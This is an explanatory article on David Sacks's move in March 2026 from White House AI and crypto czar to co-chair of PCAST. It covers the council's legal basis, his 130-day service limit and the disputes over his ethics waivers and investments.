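# David Sacks as Co-Chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

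## What happened in March 2026

David Sacks is an American technology investor who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a body of mostly outside experts that advises the US president but makes no decisions. His co-chair is Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). From the start of Donald Trump's second term, Sacks also held a more prominent job as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, which nearly everyone called "AI and crypto czar". That job ended in the last week of March 2026, a day after the White House presented him as the council's co-chair.

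The news came out in two parts, and either part alone is misleading. On Wednesday 25 March, the White House announced in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) that Trump had appointed 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and that Sacks and Kratsios would be the co-chairs. On its own, this announcement made the post look like an addition to what Sacks already did. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* presented it that way, quoting an unnamed senior adviser to the president who promised that Sacks would "always be his crypto and AI czar".

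On Thursday 26 March, a Bloomberg Television interviewer asked Sacks whether PCAST was now his main way of serving the administration. According to the transcript on Dailymotion, he said yes. He had spent the first year as a special government employee, a temporary official with an allowance of 130 days, and "We've now used up that time." He did not explicitly say that he was leaving a job, and went straight on to the topics he could now advise on. Nandita Bose reported for Reuters the same day that he was stepping down as AI and crypto czar. An administration official confirmed it to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Bloomberg headlined its own article *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026), after his comment that Congress might pass AI legislation within months.

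Bose also recalled that Sacks had said earlier in March that the US should "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran, a rare such call from a prominent figure in the administration. She did not link the remark to his departure, and the only reason Sacks gave for leaving was the day count.

### The two co-chairs

Sacks was 52 when Trump picked him. He came to the US from South Africa as a child, studied at Stanford and became known as chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). He later produced the Hollywood satire *Thank You for Smoking* and founded Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he started the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, where he is still a partner. Many people outside the industry know him as a co-host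 of *All-In*, a podcast on technology, business and politics. He is close to Vice President JD Vance, and in June 2024 he co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, with tickets at $300,000 each. Before his appointment, he said on the podcast that a clause in his firm's legal documents would probably keep him from taking a full-time government job, though he might consider an advisory one. That partly explains why he entered government as a temporary official.

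Kratsios has the more conventional position of the two co-chairs, which makes Sacks the unusual choice. Black Belt News Network described Kratsios as a tech investor who had been the country's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. In the second, he is director of OSTP and assistant to the president for science and technology, according to PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*. The directorship is a standing office that requires the Senate's consent, and McKenzie (2024) pointed out in *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’* that its holder typically chairs or co-chairs PCAST.

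### The council and the czar

American presidents have kept panels of scientific advisers, on and off, since Franklin Roosevelt. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, traces PCAST to a council that Roosevelt created in 1933. Harry Truman set up a science advisory committee in 1951, and Dwight Eisenhower moved it into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Richard Nixon disbanded it. Ronald Reagan had a smaller council that reported to his science adviser. According to *Trump restarts science and technology advisory council* (Thomas and Ambrose, 2019), George H. W. Bush appointed the first panel under the present name in 1990. It reported directly to the president.

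Zeitzer (2026), in *White House Announces New Members of President’s Council on Science and Technology*, writes that every president since Roosevelt has had such a committee, which slightly overstates the continuity, given what Nixon did. But every president since 1990 has had a PCAST, and each has had to re-establish it by executive order, with new members. MeriTalk adds that George W. Bush gave the council its current form in 2001. Readers may therefore see 1933, 1990, 2001 or 2025 given as the year PCAST began, and there is a case for each.

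The current PCAST operates under Trump's Executive Order 14177, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). It can have up to 24 members. All must come from outside the federal government except the two co-chairs and the US chief technology officer, if Kratsios chooses to add that official. Members are unpaid but can claim travel expenses, and the Department of Energy funds the council and provides its support staff. They advise the president on science, technology, education and innovation policy, respond to requests from him or the co-chairs, and collect ideas from universities, companies, national laboratories, states and others. PCAST also serves as two advisory panels established under acts of Congress, one on high-performance computing and the other on nanotechnology.

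The order does not let the council issue rules, spend money on programs or tell agencies what to do, though agencies must supply information when the co-chairs ask for it. When a Bloomberg Television interviewer asked Sacks whether PCAST had a mandate to coordinate government agencies, he replied that "the main goal of it is advice". He explained that the members study a subject, gather evidence and make recommendations, and that their studies "eventually can turn into policy". For that to happen, the president, an agency head or Congress has to act on a PCAST report, and they can also decline to.

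"Czar" is a nickname, with no legal meaning in American government, for an official whom the president puts in charge of a subject that cuts across several departments. Such officials usually work in the White House and have access to the president, but they run no department and must coordinate and persuade the people who do. Sacks's post fitted this pattern, since it was advisory and needed no Senate confirmation, as McKenzie noted. Bloomberg reported at the time that the cryptocurrency industry expected him to give it direct access to the White House and to act as a go-between for Trump, Congress and the financial regulators.

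An interview from December 2025 gives a fair idea of how Sacks's job as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto worked. Trump had just ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the task force was to consult the Special Advisor from time to time. In the radio interview, *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), Hugh Hewitt asked whether this meant sitting down with Justice Department lawyers every now and then. Sacks said it did, and that they would work out together which state laws were the most egregious. He therefore had a say in which laws to challenge, though the power to sue belonged to the Justice Department.

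### From December 2024 to March 2026

On 5 December 2024, President-elect Trump announced that Sacks would be "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar" and would "also lead" the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* (Trump, 2024) describes the czar's duties at some length, then mentions the council in a single sentence at the end of the same paragraph. Bloomberg gave the council one line in a long article about the czar job. McKenzie, who covers science policy, put PCAST first and was struck by the speed of the appointment, because the council was inactive for nearly three years during Trump's first term.

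The statement suggests that Sacks was to lead the council alone at that point. Seven weeks later, on 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14177, which made the assistant to the president for science and technology and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto co-chairs. The order contains no personal names, so Kratsios and Sacks became co-chairs through the offices they held. Harvey (2025), in *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council*, reported on the order the next morning and expected climate and environmental science to receive less attention than AI.

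For the next 14 months, the council had two co-chairs and no other publicly named members. Under the order, PCAST would expire after two years unless Trump extended it. According to an editors' note in the Federal Register (2025), he did so by a further order on 29 September 2025, before he had filled the council. Joe Biden had named his members just under eight months after signing his own order. The delay in Trump's first term was longer, but it came before the order. He signed that order in October 2019, 33 months after the previous council had last met, and named the first members at the same time.

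Hewitt had already introduced Sacks to listeners as chair of PCAST on 16 December 2025, three months before the White House release.

On 19 February 2026, Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, and 24 other House Democrats wrote to Kratsios and "Chairman Sacks" to complain that they could find no recent public record of who was on the council or what it had done (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). They wrote that the newest PCAST material on OSTP's website dated from 2021, and that the administration's review of its 2025 achievements in science and technology did not mention the council. They asked for a formal report on PCAST's current membership, initiatives, meeting schedule and any achievements from the past year.

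Most of the letter is about funding. The signatories opposed the president's 2026 budget proposal, which sought to cut total federal spending on research and development by 22 percent, and they cited the council's silence as another sign of neglect. They had a political reason to make the council look idle, but their description of its membership seems accurate, since the White House called the people it named in March the council's first members. Those appointments came 34 days after the letter. The timing suggests a connection but is weak evidence on its own, because the recruitment of a dozen chief executives and founders may well have been under way for some time.

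The 25 March release named 13 people to a council that already existed. Sacks told Bloomberg Television that the president had named "the first 15 people", which matches the release's 13 plus the two co-chairs. The co-chairs count toward the council's limit of 24, so nine seats remained open.

The executive order establishing PCAST is dated 23 January 2025, but several outlets got the date wrong. Fox Business reported that Trump had established the council by an executive order "on Wednesday", meaning 25 March 2026. Deseret News (2026) put the order about two months before the appointments, perhaps because someone read January 2025 as January 2026. MeriTalk put it on Trump's first day in office, three days too early. Harvey wrote about the order the day after it was issued, and PYMNTS, reporting on the March appointments, also put the council's establishment in January 2025. Taylor (2026),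 in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, correctly reported that the March announcement "confirmed" Sacks and Kratsios in roles that Trump had previewed in early 2025.

Trump had promised Sacks the council more than 15 months before March 2026, in the same statement that made him czar, and Sacks held both titles for most of that time. In the week of 25 March he gained 13 colleagues on the council and gave up the czar's job. Misdating the council's creation to March 2026 matters more than most such errors because it makes the co-chairmanship look like a new position made for Sacks as his days ran out.

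## Whether the post widened or narrowed his role

Sacks held two jobs until March 2026 and one afterwards, so his role shrank in terms of the number of jobs. Reports that it grew have some basis, because the job he kept covers more subjects than the one he gave up, and Sacks described the change as an expansion.

### What a co-chair can do

In the first section of Executive Order 14177, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump names artificial intelligence, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology as examples of technologies that could "reshape the global balance of power", and complains of "ideological dogmas" in science. The section is not binding, but it shows that AI was one subject among several from the beginning. The order mentions cryptocurrency only in the title of Sacks's office.

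Section 2 sets the council's size and gives the co-chairs their seats. The co-chairs may name up to two vice chairs from the outside members to help them lead and organize the council. They have no formal say in choosing those members, whom the president appoints.

Under Section 3, PCAST must meet regularly. It gives policy advice and supplies technical information on the economy, American workers, national and homeland security and "other topics". Its duty to answer requests from the co-chairs is probably the most useful provision for Sacks, because it lets him put a question to a group of technology executives without waiting for Trump to ask it. A different body, the cabinet-level National Science and Technology Council, coordinates the science work of federal agencies, and PCAST gives it outside advice only on request.

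Section 4 contains the closest thing a co-chair has to power over anyone. Agencies must supply information that the co-chairs request, but only where the law permits it and the council needs the material for its functions. The co-chairs may also request security clearance decisions for members so that the council can advise on classified matters, and PCAST consults them when it sets up subcommittees or technical groups.

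The council has little money or staff. The Energy Department supports it from funds that Congress has already appropriated. The department's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), written for the council of Trump's first term, put the cost of supporting up to 17 members at about $1 million a year, including two staff. It called the council's duties "solely advisory". Under the charter, a government official, the designated federal officer, approved or called every meeting, prepared every agenda and could end a meeting in the public interest. Meetings were open to the public unless the energy secretary closed them.

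Much of this came from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on committees of outside advisers. Congress wanted such committees to give advice that is relevant, objective and open to the public, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Advisory Committee Management*. The current council has its own order and more members, but the same law covers it. In the Federal Register's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), Trump extended PCAST until 30 September 2027 and assigned his own duties under the Act for the council to the Secretary of Energy. Sacks and Kratsios therefore probably work within limits much like those of 2019.

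The order ends with standard language that preserves every department's legal authority and the budget office's role in spending and legislative proposals. As co-chair, Sacks can recommend action by the Commerce Department, a program for the president's budget or an administration position on a bill, but he cannot make those decisions himself.

### What the czar did

As czar, Sacks could not give those instructions either. When Trump announced the job in December 2024, he wrote that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in AI and cryptocurrency, as Bloomberg reported, and that he would work on a legal framework for the crypto industry. The word "guide" is vague, and Sacks and the White House determined what the job involved in practice.

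Fox Business listed what came out of those 14 months. On AI, the list included a July 2025 action plan with more than 90 federal policy initiatives, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, and a national policy framework that the White House published days before the PCAST announcement. On crypto, it included a presidential working group, a government bitcoin reserve and the first major federal law on digital assets. The list mixes things Sacks drove with things he helped with and things Trump or Congress did while he was in office, so it is a poor measure of his personal influence. Bose was more specific, writing that Sacks "presided over a loosening" of Biden-era restrictions on shipping AI chips to China.

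Most of these items required several parts of the government to act, and Trump's orders gave the czar a place in that process. The attorney general's task force on state AI laws was to consult him, and under Trump's January 2025 order on digital assets he chaired the working group, whose members included the treasury secretary and the heads of the financial regulators. The working group's members ran agencies, while PCAST's members, apart from Kratsios, run or used to run companies or laboratories.

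If Sacks thought a chip export rule was too strict when he was czar, he could raise it with the officials drafting it and appeal to the president if they disagreed. As co-chair, he can ask the agency for its data, have the council study the subject and send Trump a recommendation. This is slower, and the officials may finish the rule before the report arrives. A written report from a group of prominent executives may carry more weight with Congress or the press than one adviser's opinion, but this route leaves Sacks out of the drafting.

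### The case that the role grew

The argument for a wider role comes mainly from the Fox Business article of 25 March. Fox Business used the phrase "expanding AI, crypto role" in the headline and wrote that the appointment put Sacks in a position to "oversee" a broader range of technology issues. "Oversee" was wrong whether or not he kept the czar job, because a PCAST co-chair oversees only the council.

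The rest came from the unnamed senior adviser to the president, whom Fox cited in reporting that Sacks would continue as czar while taking on a broader portfolio. The Indian news agency ANI repeated the claim without adding a second source. The adviser's quoted words are weaker than Fox's paraphrase. The adviser promised that Sacks would "always" be Trump's czar and said that, "to the admin more broadly", the new role would let him advise on a wider range of critical technology. "Always" sounds more like a compliment than a statement about employment. The adviser may also have told Fox plainly that the post would continue, but if so, that information was out of date within a day.

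Sacks himself made a better case that the post widened his role. He told Bloomberg Television on 26 March that as co-chair he could now make recommendations on "not just AI but an expanded range of technology topics". *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (TechCrunch, 2026) also includes his next sentence: "So yes, this is how I'll be involved moving forward." He was describing a replacement for his old job, and he said in the same interview that he had used up his allotted days. His "expanded range" therefore does not support the Fox account, in which he would hold both jobs.

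The official who confirmed Sacks's exit to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, also contradicted the Fox version, saying he would "no longer serve" as czar. The site added that his 130 days had not been consecutive. Sacks's own answer that PCAST's main goal is advice also counts against the Fox version, since coordination was a large part of the czar's job.

As co-chair on 26 March 2026, Sacks had no formal powers that he had lacked a week earlier. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) had already given one of the two chairs to "the White House A.I. and Crypto Czar". Even PYMNTS, which correctly reported that Sacks had left the czar post, described the co-chairmanship as a new role.

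### Subjects, authority, time and access

"Wider" can mean several things here, and the answer changes with the meaning.

PCAST covers all of science, technology, education and innovation policy, while the czar job covered only AI and crypto. But Sacks had held both jobs since January 2025, so he gained no new subjects in March, only people to help him study the ones he had. Thirteen members might produce a serious report on fusion energy or quantum computing, which two co-chairs alone could hardly have done, so his "now" is fair in a practical sense. Still, the council's work may be narrower than its remit. The White House said that the council would focus on what emerging technologies mean for American workers, and Taylor judged the new membership more narrowly concerned with technology development than earlier ones. In his own post on the appointments, Sacks singled out AI and grouped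 everything else as "other cutting-edge technologies".

The clearest change is that his authority over agencies, which was always limited, shrank. An agency official who got a call from the president's czar, and knew that a presidential order said to consult him, had good reason to call back. As co-chair he can only ask that official for information, which he could already do as czar. Because a czar's authority comes from the president anyway, a co-chair who still has Trump's confidence might have just as much influence in a single phone call. That is less plausible for the weekly work of drafting orders and settling disputes between departments, which is not part of a PCAST co-chair's job.

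The council seat seems to allow longer service than the czar job. The czar job came with a limited number of days, while PCAST runs until September 2027 and Trump can extend it again. The seat is not secure, since the 2019 charter had members serving "at the pleasure of the President" and there is no reason to think Trump has since given up the right to dismiss them. It also takes much less time, because the council meets only every few months, so a chairman can serve for years without using many of his days. But Sacks already had the seat when he lost the czar job in March, so the change did not extend his service.

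Access to the president is harder to judge. *David Sacks is done as AI czar* predicted that he would be "much further from power", which seems right about his formal position in March. The czar belonged to the White House staff. Under the 2019 charter, PCAST reported to the president at its meetings with him and otherwise through the director of OSTP. If the same arrangement holds now, the council's regular channel to Trump runs through Kratsios, who would be talking to the president's staff anyway in his full-time White House job. The order gives the two co-chairs equal rank, but Kratsios probably had better access to the president once Sacks left the White House.

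An adviser's influence with this president depends only partly on formal position. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to Sacks, told readers not to "be fooled" by his departure, because Trump had just put him at the head of a council full of his venture capital and Silicon Valley peers. Bloomberg still called him a "White House adviser" when it reported on the interview in which he said his time was up. According to Bose, he also told the interviewer that he would keep helping with Trump's AI framework. None of this guaranteed him meetings, but it suggests that in late March people in Washington expected Trump to keep listening to him, which is useful to an adviser while the expectation lasts.

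### Why the czar job ended

Sacks said his role changed because he had used up his allotted days. The Verge, a technology news site, saw the change as a demotion, coming after fights over preemption (federal law overriding state AI laws) and his remarks on the Iran war. Inabinet (2026), in *Clock Expires on David Sacks as Trump's AI and Crypto Czar*, noted the day count but thought the exact reason was still unknown.

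There is good evidence for the day-count explanation. Bloomberg reported the limit in December 2024, the day after Trump announced the job. A regular White House job would have avoided the limit, but given the clause in his firm's documents, Sacks would very likely have had to give up his position at Craft Ventures. So he was always going to have to leave or pause at some point, and the administration official gave The Daily Signal the same reason that Sacks gave.

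The limit has two problems as a complete explanation. First, it applies to each 12-month period, so the allowance should eventually renew, and a White House that badly wanted its czar back could have waited. Second, the senior adviser who spoke to Fox Business seems not to have known that the job was about to end. Anyone could have worked out the date in advance, so one would expect the White House to have an agreed statement ready. Perhaps the adviser was only being kind, or perhaps the announcement was badly coordinated, which is common.

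The case for a demotion rests mostly on timing. His remark about Iran came earlier in the same month, and preemption had made him enemies in both parties. Presidents do reassign advisers who become inconvenient, and an advisory council is a traditional place to send them. But Trump had promised him the council seat in December 2024, so it wasn't invented in March as a consolation. On the day he announced his exit, Sacks also spoke for the administration on television about its main AI proposal, telling Bloomberg, "We've gotten a very good reception from Capitol Hill." It would be odd to give that task to someone the president had just pushed out for disloyalty.

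Most likely, Sacks used up his allotted days, nobody in the White House thought it worth the trouble to find a way around the limit, and he already had another title to fall back on. Friction over Iran or state laws may have made officials less inclined to try, but there is no direct evidence either way. The motive makes little difference to what he could do afterwards, because a co-chair has the same powers under the order whether Trump demoted him or he ran out of days.

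### An office he no longer holds

Under the order, Sacks held his chair through his office as Special Advisor. Foushee (2026) and her colleagues correctly used both titles for him in their February letter, but he left the advisor's office on or about 26 March. Read literally, the order would have ended his chairmanship along with the czar job, a difficulty that the March coverage mostly passed over.

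Trump could have solved this by amending the order, but he does not appear to have done so. The September 2025 extension, issued six months before Sacks left, did not change the clause on co-chairs. In August 2026, the editors' notes at the Federal Register still listed that extension as the only later change to the order. The White House's PCAST page, in a version dated 26 October 2026, still cited Executive Order 14177 as the council's basis.

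No separate appointment document for Sacks has been found either, though an unpublished one may exist. In its March release, the White House wrote that the council "will be co-chaired by" Sacks and Kratsios, without giving an office for either man, and left Sacks off its list of the 13 people Trump had appointed. The omission makes sense if he was still Special Advisor on 25 March and that office entitled him to a seat, but it leaves open what entitled him to one from the next day on. *David Sacks*, a profile by the American Institute of Physics, dates his appointment as co-chair to 23 January 2025. Trump signed the order that day, so the date probably comes from the order and not from a document naming Sacks.

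One possibility is that he kept the title of Special Advisor but stopped working days under it, which would fit the senior adviser's "always". Zeitzer still described him as Special Advisor on 9 April, but she was summarizing the order and may have copied the title from it. The official's statement to The Daily Signal counts against this reading.

Another reading is that Trump now treats Sacks as one of the outside members whom the president may appoint, and has made him co-chair by announcement. But the order reserves both chairs for the two officials and offers outside members nothing higher than vice chair, so on this reading Trump has departed from his own order. The legal consequences would be limited. An executive order is the president's instruction to his own branch of government, and he can replace it whenever he likes. This one also includes the usual clause stating that it creates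 no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A critic who thought Sacks had no valid claim to the chair could complain to Congress or the press, but could not sue based on the order.

In 2019, all council members except the OSTP director served as special government employees, the same kind of temporary official Sacks had been as czar. If that is still the practice and Sacks is an outside member, he left one such position because he had used up his allowed days, yet continued in another.

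The gap probably matters little in everyday work, because PCAST's reports have no legal force that a faulty appointment could undermine. It is most likely to cause trouble under Section 4, which requires agencies to supply information "when requested by the PCAST Co-Chairs". An agency that did not want to answer Sacks could question his authority to ask. Kratsios, whose office nobody disputes, could then send the request himself, although the order's plural "Co-Chairs" leaves unclear whether one can act alone.

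If Trump named a new Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the order as it stands would make that person co-chair of PCAST, and Sacks would have only the March press release to support his claim to the position. Wyde, a newsletter that covers crypto policy, reported in March that the White House would not name a successor, and Sacks has no rival for the chair while the office is vacant. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of a new White House task force on the risks and opportunities of AI. DiMolfetta's report was headlined *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), but leading the task force does not make Clayton Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

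## His legal status and financial interests

Because the paperwork for Sacks's role as co-chair is incomplete, it is also hard to tell which ethics rules apply to him now. As czar, by contrast, he was a special government employee, which let him work on AI and crypto policy while he remained a partner at Craft Ventures.

### The rules he worked under as czar

Under 18 U.S.C. 202, a special government employee performs temporary duties for the government, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any period of 365 consecutive days. Congress created the category so that agencies could bring in experts temporarily without making them give up their careers, and it relaxed some ethics rules for them. 18 U.S.C. 209 bars most federal employees from taking private pay for their government work, but it exempts special government employees. *If White House employees are working for free*, an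 analysis by the Washington watchdog group CREW, points out that the ban also exempts people who take no government salary. Sacks was an unpaid special government employee, so he was exempt on both grounds.

The main conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, applied to him. It makes it a crime for an official to participate personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect the finances of the official or the official's spouse, business partner or outside employer. A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group such as an industry. A rule for crypto exchanges would count, but general advice to spend more on science usually would not.

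An official with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or get a waiver, which makes it legal to work on the matter while keeping the financial interest. Under section 208(b)(1), the official responsible for the appointment can grant a waiver after deciding that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the person's work.

### Counting to 130

Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks on 17 September 2025 to ask whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). They counted from the inauguration on 20 January. He would have reached his 130th day on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. The date of the letter was the 167th business day.

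A full-time czar would have been well over the limit by these figures, but Sacks may not have been, because he said he worked part-time. In December 2024 he announced that he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Craft Ventures said he was splitting his weeks between the two to stay under 130 days, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar.

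Counting only days worked is close to the official method. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, counts any day on which the employee is paid or does more than trivial work. For an unpaid adviser, that leaves the days worked. Deciding what counts as work is harder. If Sacks flew home on a Wednesday and spent two hours of Thursday on calls with White House staff, Thursday should probably count. Warren and her colleagues asked about meetings and emails outside Washington for this reason. They also wanted a list of every day he had served, but none appears to have become public.

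Under the White House's method, 130 days could last until March 2026. Sacks announced his exit on 26 March 2026, 431 calendar days and 296 business days after the inauguration. Spread over that period, 130 days is a little over two days a week, roughly the schedule he described. Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, equated 130 days a year with working about every other week.

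It is harder to explain how he could have "used up" his time in late March, because the limit applies to each 365-day period. If the White House measured the year from his start in January 2025, a new allowance began on 20 January 2026. He couldn't have used that up by 26 March, 65 days later, even if he had worked every day.

The statute's wording points to a rolling count of the days worked in the previous 365. Under that count, a person who works a steady two and a half days a week never runs out of days, because an old day drops out for each new one added. Sacks could have run out in late March only if he had worked an uneven schedule and few old days were about to drop out.

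The White House may have treated 130 days as the limit for the whole job, which would be stricter than the law requires. Or its lawyers may have been reluctant to renew the arrangement. As Warren and her colleagues noted, a special government employee's status depends on how many days the government expects the person to serve, and a second year of nearly half-time work would have made it harder to defend calling the job temporary.

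The Revolving Door Project notes that special government employees largely track their own workdays and that no mechanism exists to remove one who stays too long. It doubts that good faith had anything to do with Sacks's departure. There is no public evidence that he exceeded the limit, but without a list of the days he worked, nobody outside the government can confirm that he kept to it.

### What he sold and what he kept

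White House counsel David Warrington signed the first waiver, which covered crypto, on 5 March 2025. According to NBC New York's *David Sacks sold $200 million in crypto-related holdings*, Sacks and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, of which at least $85 million was his own. They sold all their bitcoin, ether and solana, and Sacks sold his shares in the exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood. He had also begun to sell his interests in crypto investment funds. Loizos wrote that Sacks was leaving about 90 venture funds, including funds run by Sequoia.

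He kept stakes in private crypto companies, mostly through Craft. These stakes were hard to sell quickly and made up less than 3.8 percent of his total investment assets, according to a May 2025 letter from Warren to OGE (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, Weiss (2025) identified the two largest. BitGo, which stores digital assets for clients, made up about 2.5 percent of his assets, and Lightning Labs, which develops bitcoin software, made up about 1.1 percent.

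The Lever quoted the waiver as covering conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". In ethics law, "general applicability" includes a rule or bill that affects the whole industry, but not a contract with BitGo or an enforcement case against it. The Lever's term "blanket" waiver is therefore fair only for industry-wide policy. On the quoted wording, Sacks could help shape crypto regulation but would still have had to stay out of a decision about one of his own companies.

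The second waiver dealt with AI. Axios (2025) reported in mid-June that the White House had just posted a memo under which Sacks was selling his holdings in companies such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Loizos dates this waiver to June and the New York Times dates it to March, so the White House may have signed it in the spring and published it later. The White House said that Sacks had sold or begun to sell "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

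### The dispute over his investments

The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), published at the end of November, made the ethics question much more prominent. Its reporters examined his filings, counted 708 technology investments that he still held, directly or through Craft, and judged that 449 of these had ties to AI. The waiver labeled only 11 of the 449 "A.I. Interests". It classed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although all of them promoted AI products or services. Of the 449, 41 had "AI" in their names. The waiver listed Palantir, a data-analysis company that advertises "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision", as software as a service.

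The figures of 449 remaining AI investments and 99 percent sold could both be correct if Sacks sold a few very large positions and kept hundreds of small ones. The Times counted companies, so a tiny stake in a start-up counts as much as a large one in Palantir. The White House gave the share of his holdings that he had sold, presumably by value, and included only holdings that it considered a possible conflict.

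The classification therefore matters more than either total. The White House wrote in the waiver that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but that many probably would at some point. That was a weak reason not to count them as AI companies. Start-up investors profit from what a company becomes, and by 2025 it was not hard to guess that a software company would soon sell AI. Jessica Hoffman, a spokeswoman for Sacks, told the Times that OGE had determined which types of AI company he should sell and which he could keep. If so, Sacks complied with OGE's decision, and the fault lies in the decision itself.

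Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, objected to the method behind the waivers. She told Loizos that the crypto waiver listed percentages of Sacks's assets but no dollar amounts. Forbes estimates that Sacks is a billionaire, and 3.8 percent of $1 billion would be $38 million. Clark also argued that federal regulations require officials to consider "potential profit or loss", so a small stake in a company that might grow tenfold deserves more concern than its present value suggests. This seems right for venture capital, where a few investments usually produce most of the returns.

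Clark went further in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, and called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that worked "like a presidential pardon in advance". The comparison captures their practical effect, since she doubts that anyone could prosecute him. But NPR describes such waivers as routine for special government employees, and Congress allowed for them in the conflict-of-interest law. Sacks's waivers stand out because they covered so many companies and he had so much influence over policy in the same fields.

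Sacks replied on his podcast that to serve he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He accused the Times of distorting the facts and hired a defamation law firm to write to it. The paper stood by its reporting. The cost he describes is plausible, because the holdings he gave up in xAI and large technology companies were valuable. But outsiders cannot tell whether he gained or lost overall, because the public filings omit the value of what he kept and the dates on which he sold the rest.

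He also said that OGE had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. "Approved" looks too strong, at least for the crypto waiver. Warren quoted the White House as saying that it had consulted OGE but that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House itself. Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director about a month earlier, and by May the acting director was Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative. Warren asked Greer what advice, if any, OGE had given.

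White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Times that Sacks had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he sold the investment in question or received a waiver. For about six weeks, from the inauguration to 5 March, he still held BitGo and had no crypto waiver. Trump signed his first crypto order during that time, and Sacks promoted it on Fox Business the same day. His promotion of the order does not show that he helped write it, and no public record shows which matters he avoided.

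#### Whether his policies helped his companies

BitGo is the clearest case. Sacks backed the GENIUS Act, the 2025 law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a value of one dollar. BitGo, which provides services to stablecoin issuers, celebrated the law on its website and filed to sell shares to the public in September 2025. Craft owned 7.8 percent of the company, a stake worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Hoffman replied that the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That is probably true, but the waiver was meant for this situation, in which a measure helps companies by helping their industry. Craft "exited" BitGo in 2026, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), which gives neither the month nor the price.

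The evidence on AI is thinner. In May 2025 Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, most of them made by Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited, while the Revolving Door Project says he held investments in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The group does not say how large the stake was or when he held it, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Faster growth in AI would tend to raise the value of most of a portfolio like his, but it would also benefit many other investors.

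Two other examples in the Times article depend mostly on timing. Vultron, which makes AI software for government contractors, announced $22 million in funding in July 2025 and advertised its connection to the "White House A.I. adviser". Its chief executive said it had secured the money before Sacks joined the government. Anduril, a defense company in which Sacks has a stake, won a $159 million Army contract two months after the administration's AI plan called for more military use of the technology. Anduril replied that its work with the Army began before the plan. These answers weaken any suggestion that Sacks arranged the deals, but Vultron still used his government job as a selling point, which a waiver does not prevent.

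Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, was to host a White House-backed AI summit in July 2025 and asked potential sponsors for $1 million each, offering access to a private reception. Two people who knew about the episode told the Times that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to require a co-host. Hoffman said that the reception never took place and that *All-In* lost money on the event. She added that Sacks had given up podcast income related to AI and crypto, though he could still share in ticket and tequila sales.

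After the Times investigation, a statement on the progressive news site Common Dreams called for his resignation. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of the technology industry's influence, told NPR that the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgment. The public evidence shows that Sacks had financial interests across the industries he was advising on, but not that he made a particular decision to enrich himself. The White House disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how much those interests were worth.

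### The rules for a council member

PCAST is more open than a czar's office in one respect. The public could not attend Sacks's meetings as czar, whereas the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to announce its meetings in advance, keep minutes and make its papers available to the public. The Act also requires the membership to be fairly balanced in the views it represents. However, a subcommittee that reports only to the full council can generally work in private.

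The ethics rules depend on how a member serves. Some members of federal committees are "representatives", whom an agency appoints to speak for an outside group. For example, a union official on a workplace safety committee is there to argue for the union, so it would make little sense to forbid bias. Representatives are not government employees, so the conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to them, they file no federal financial disclosure, and they have no 130-day limit.

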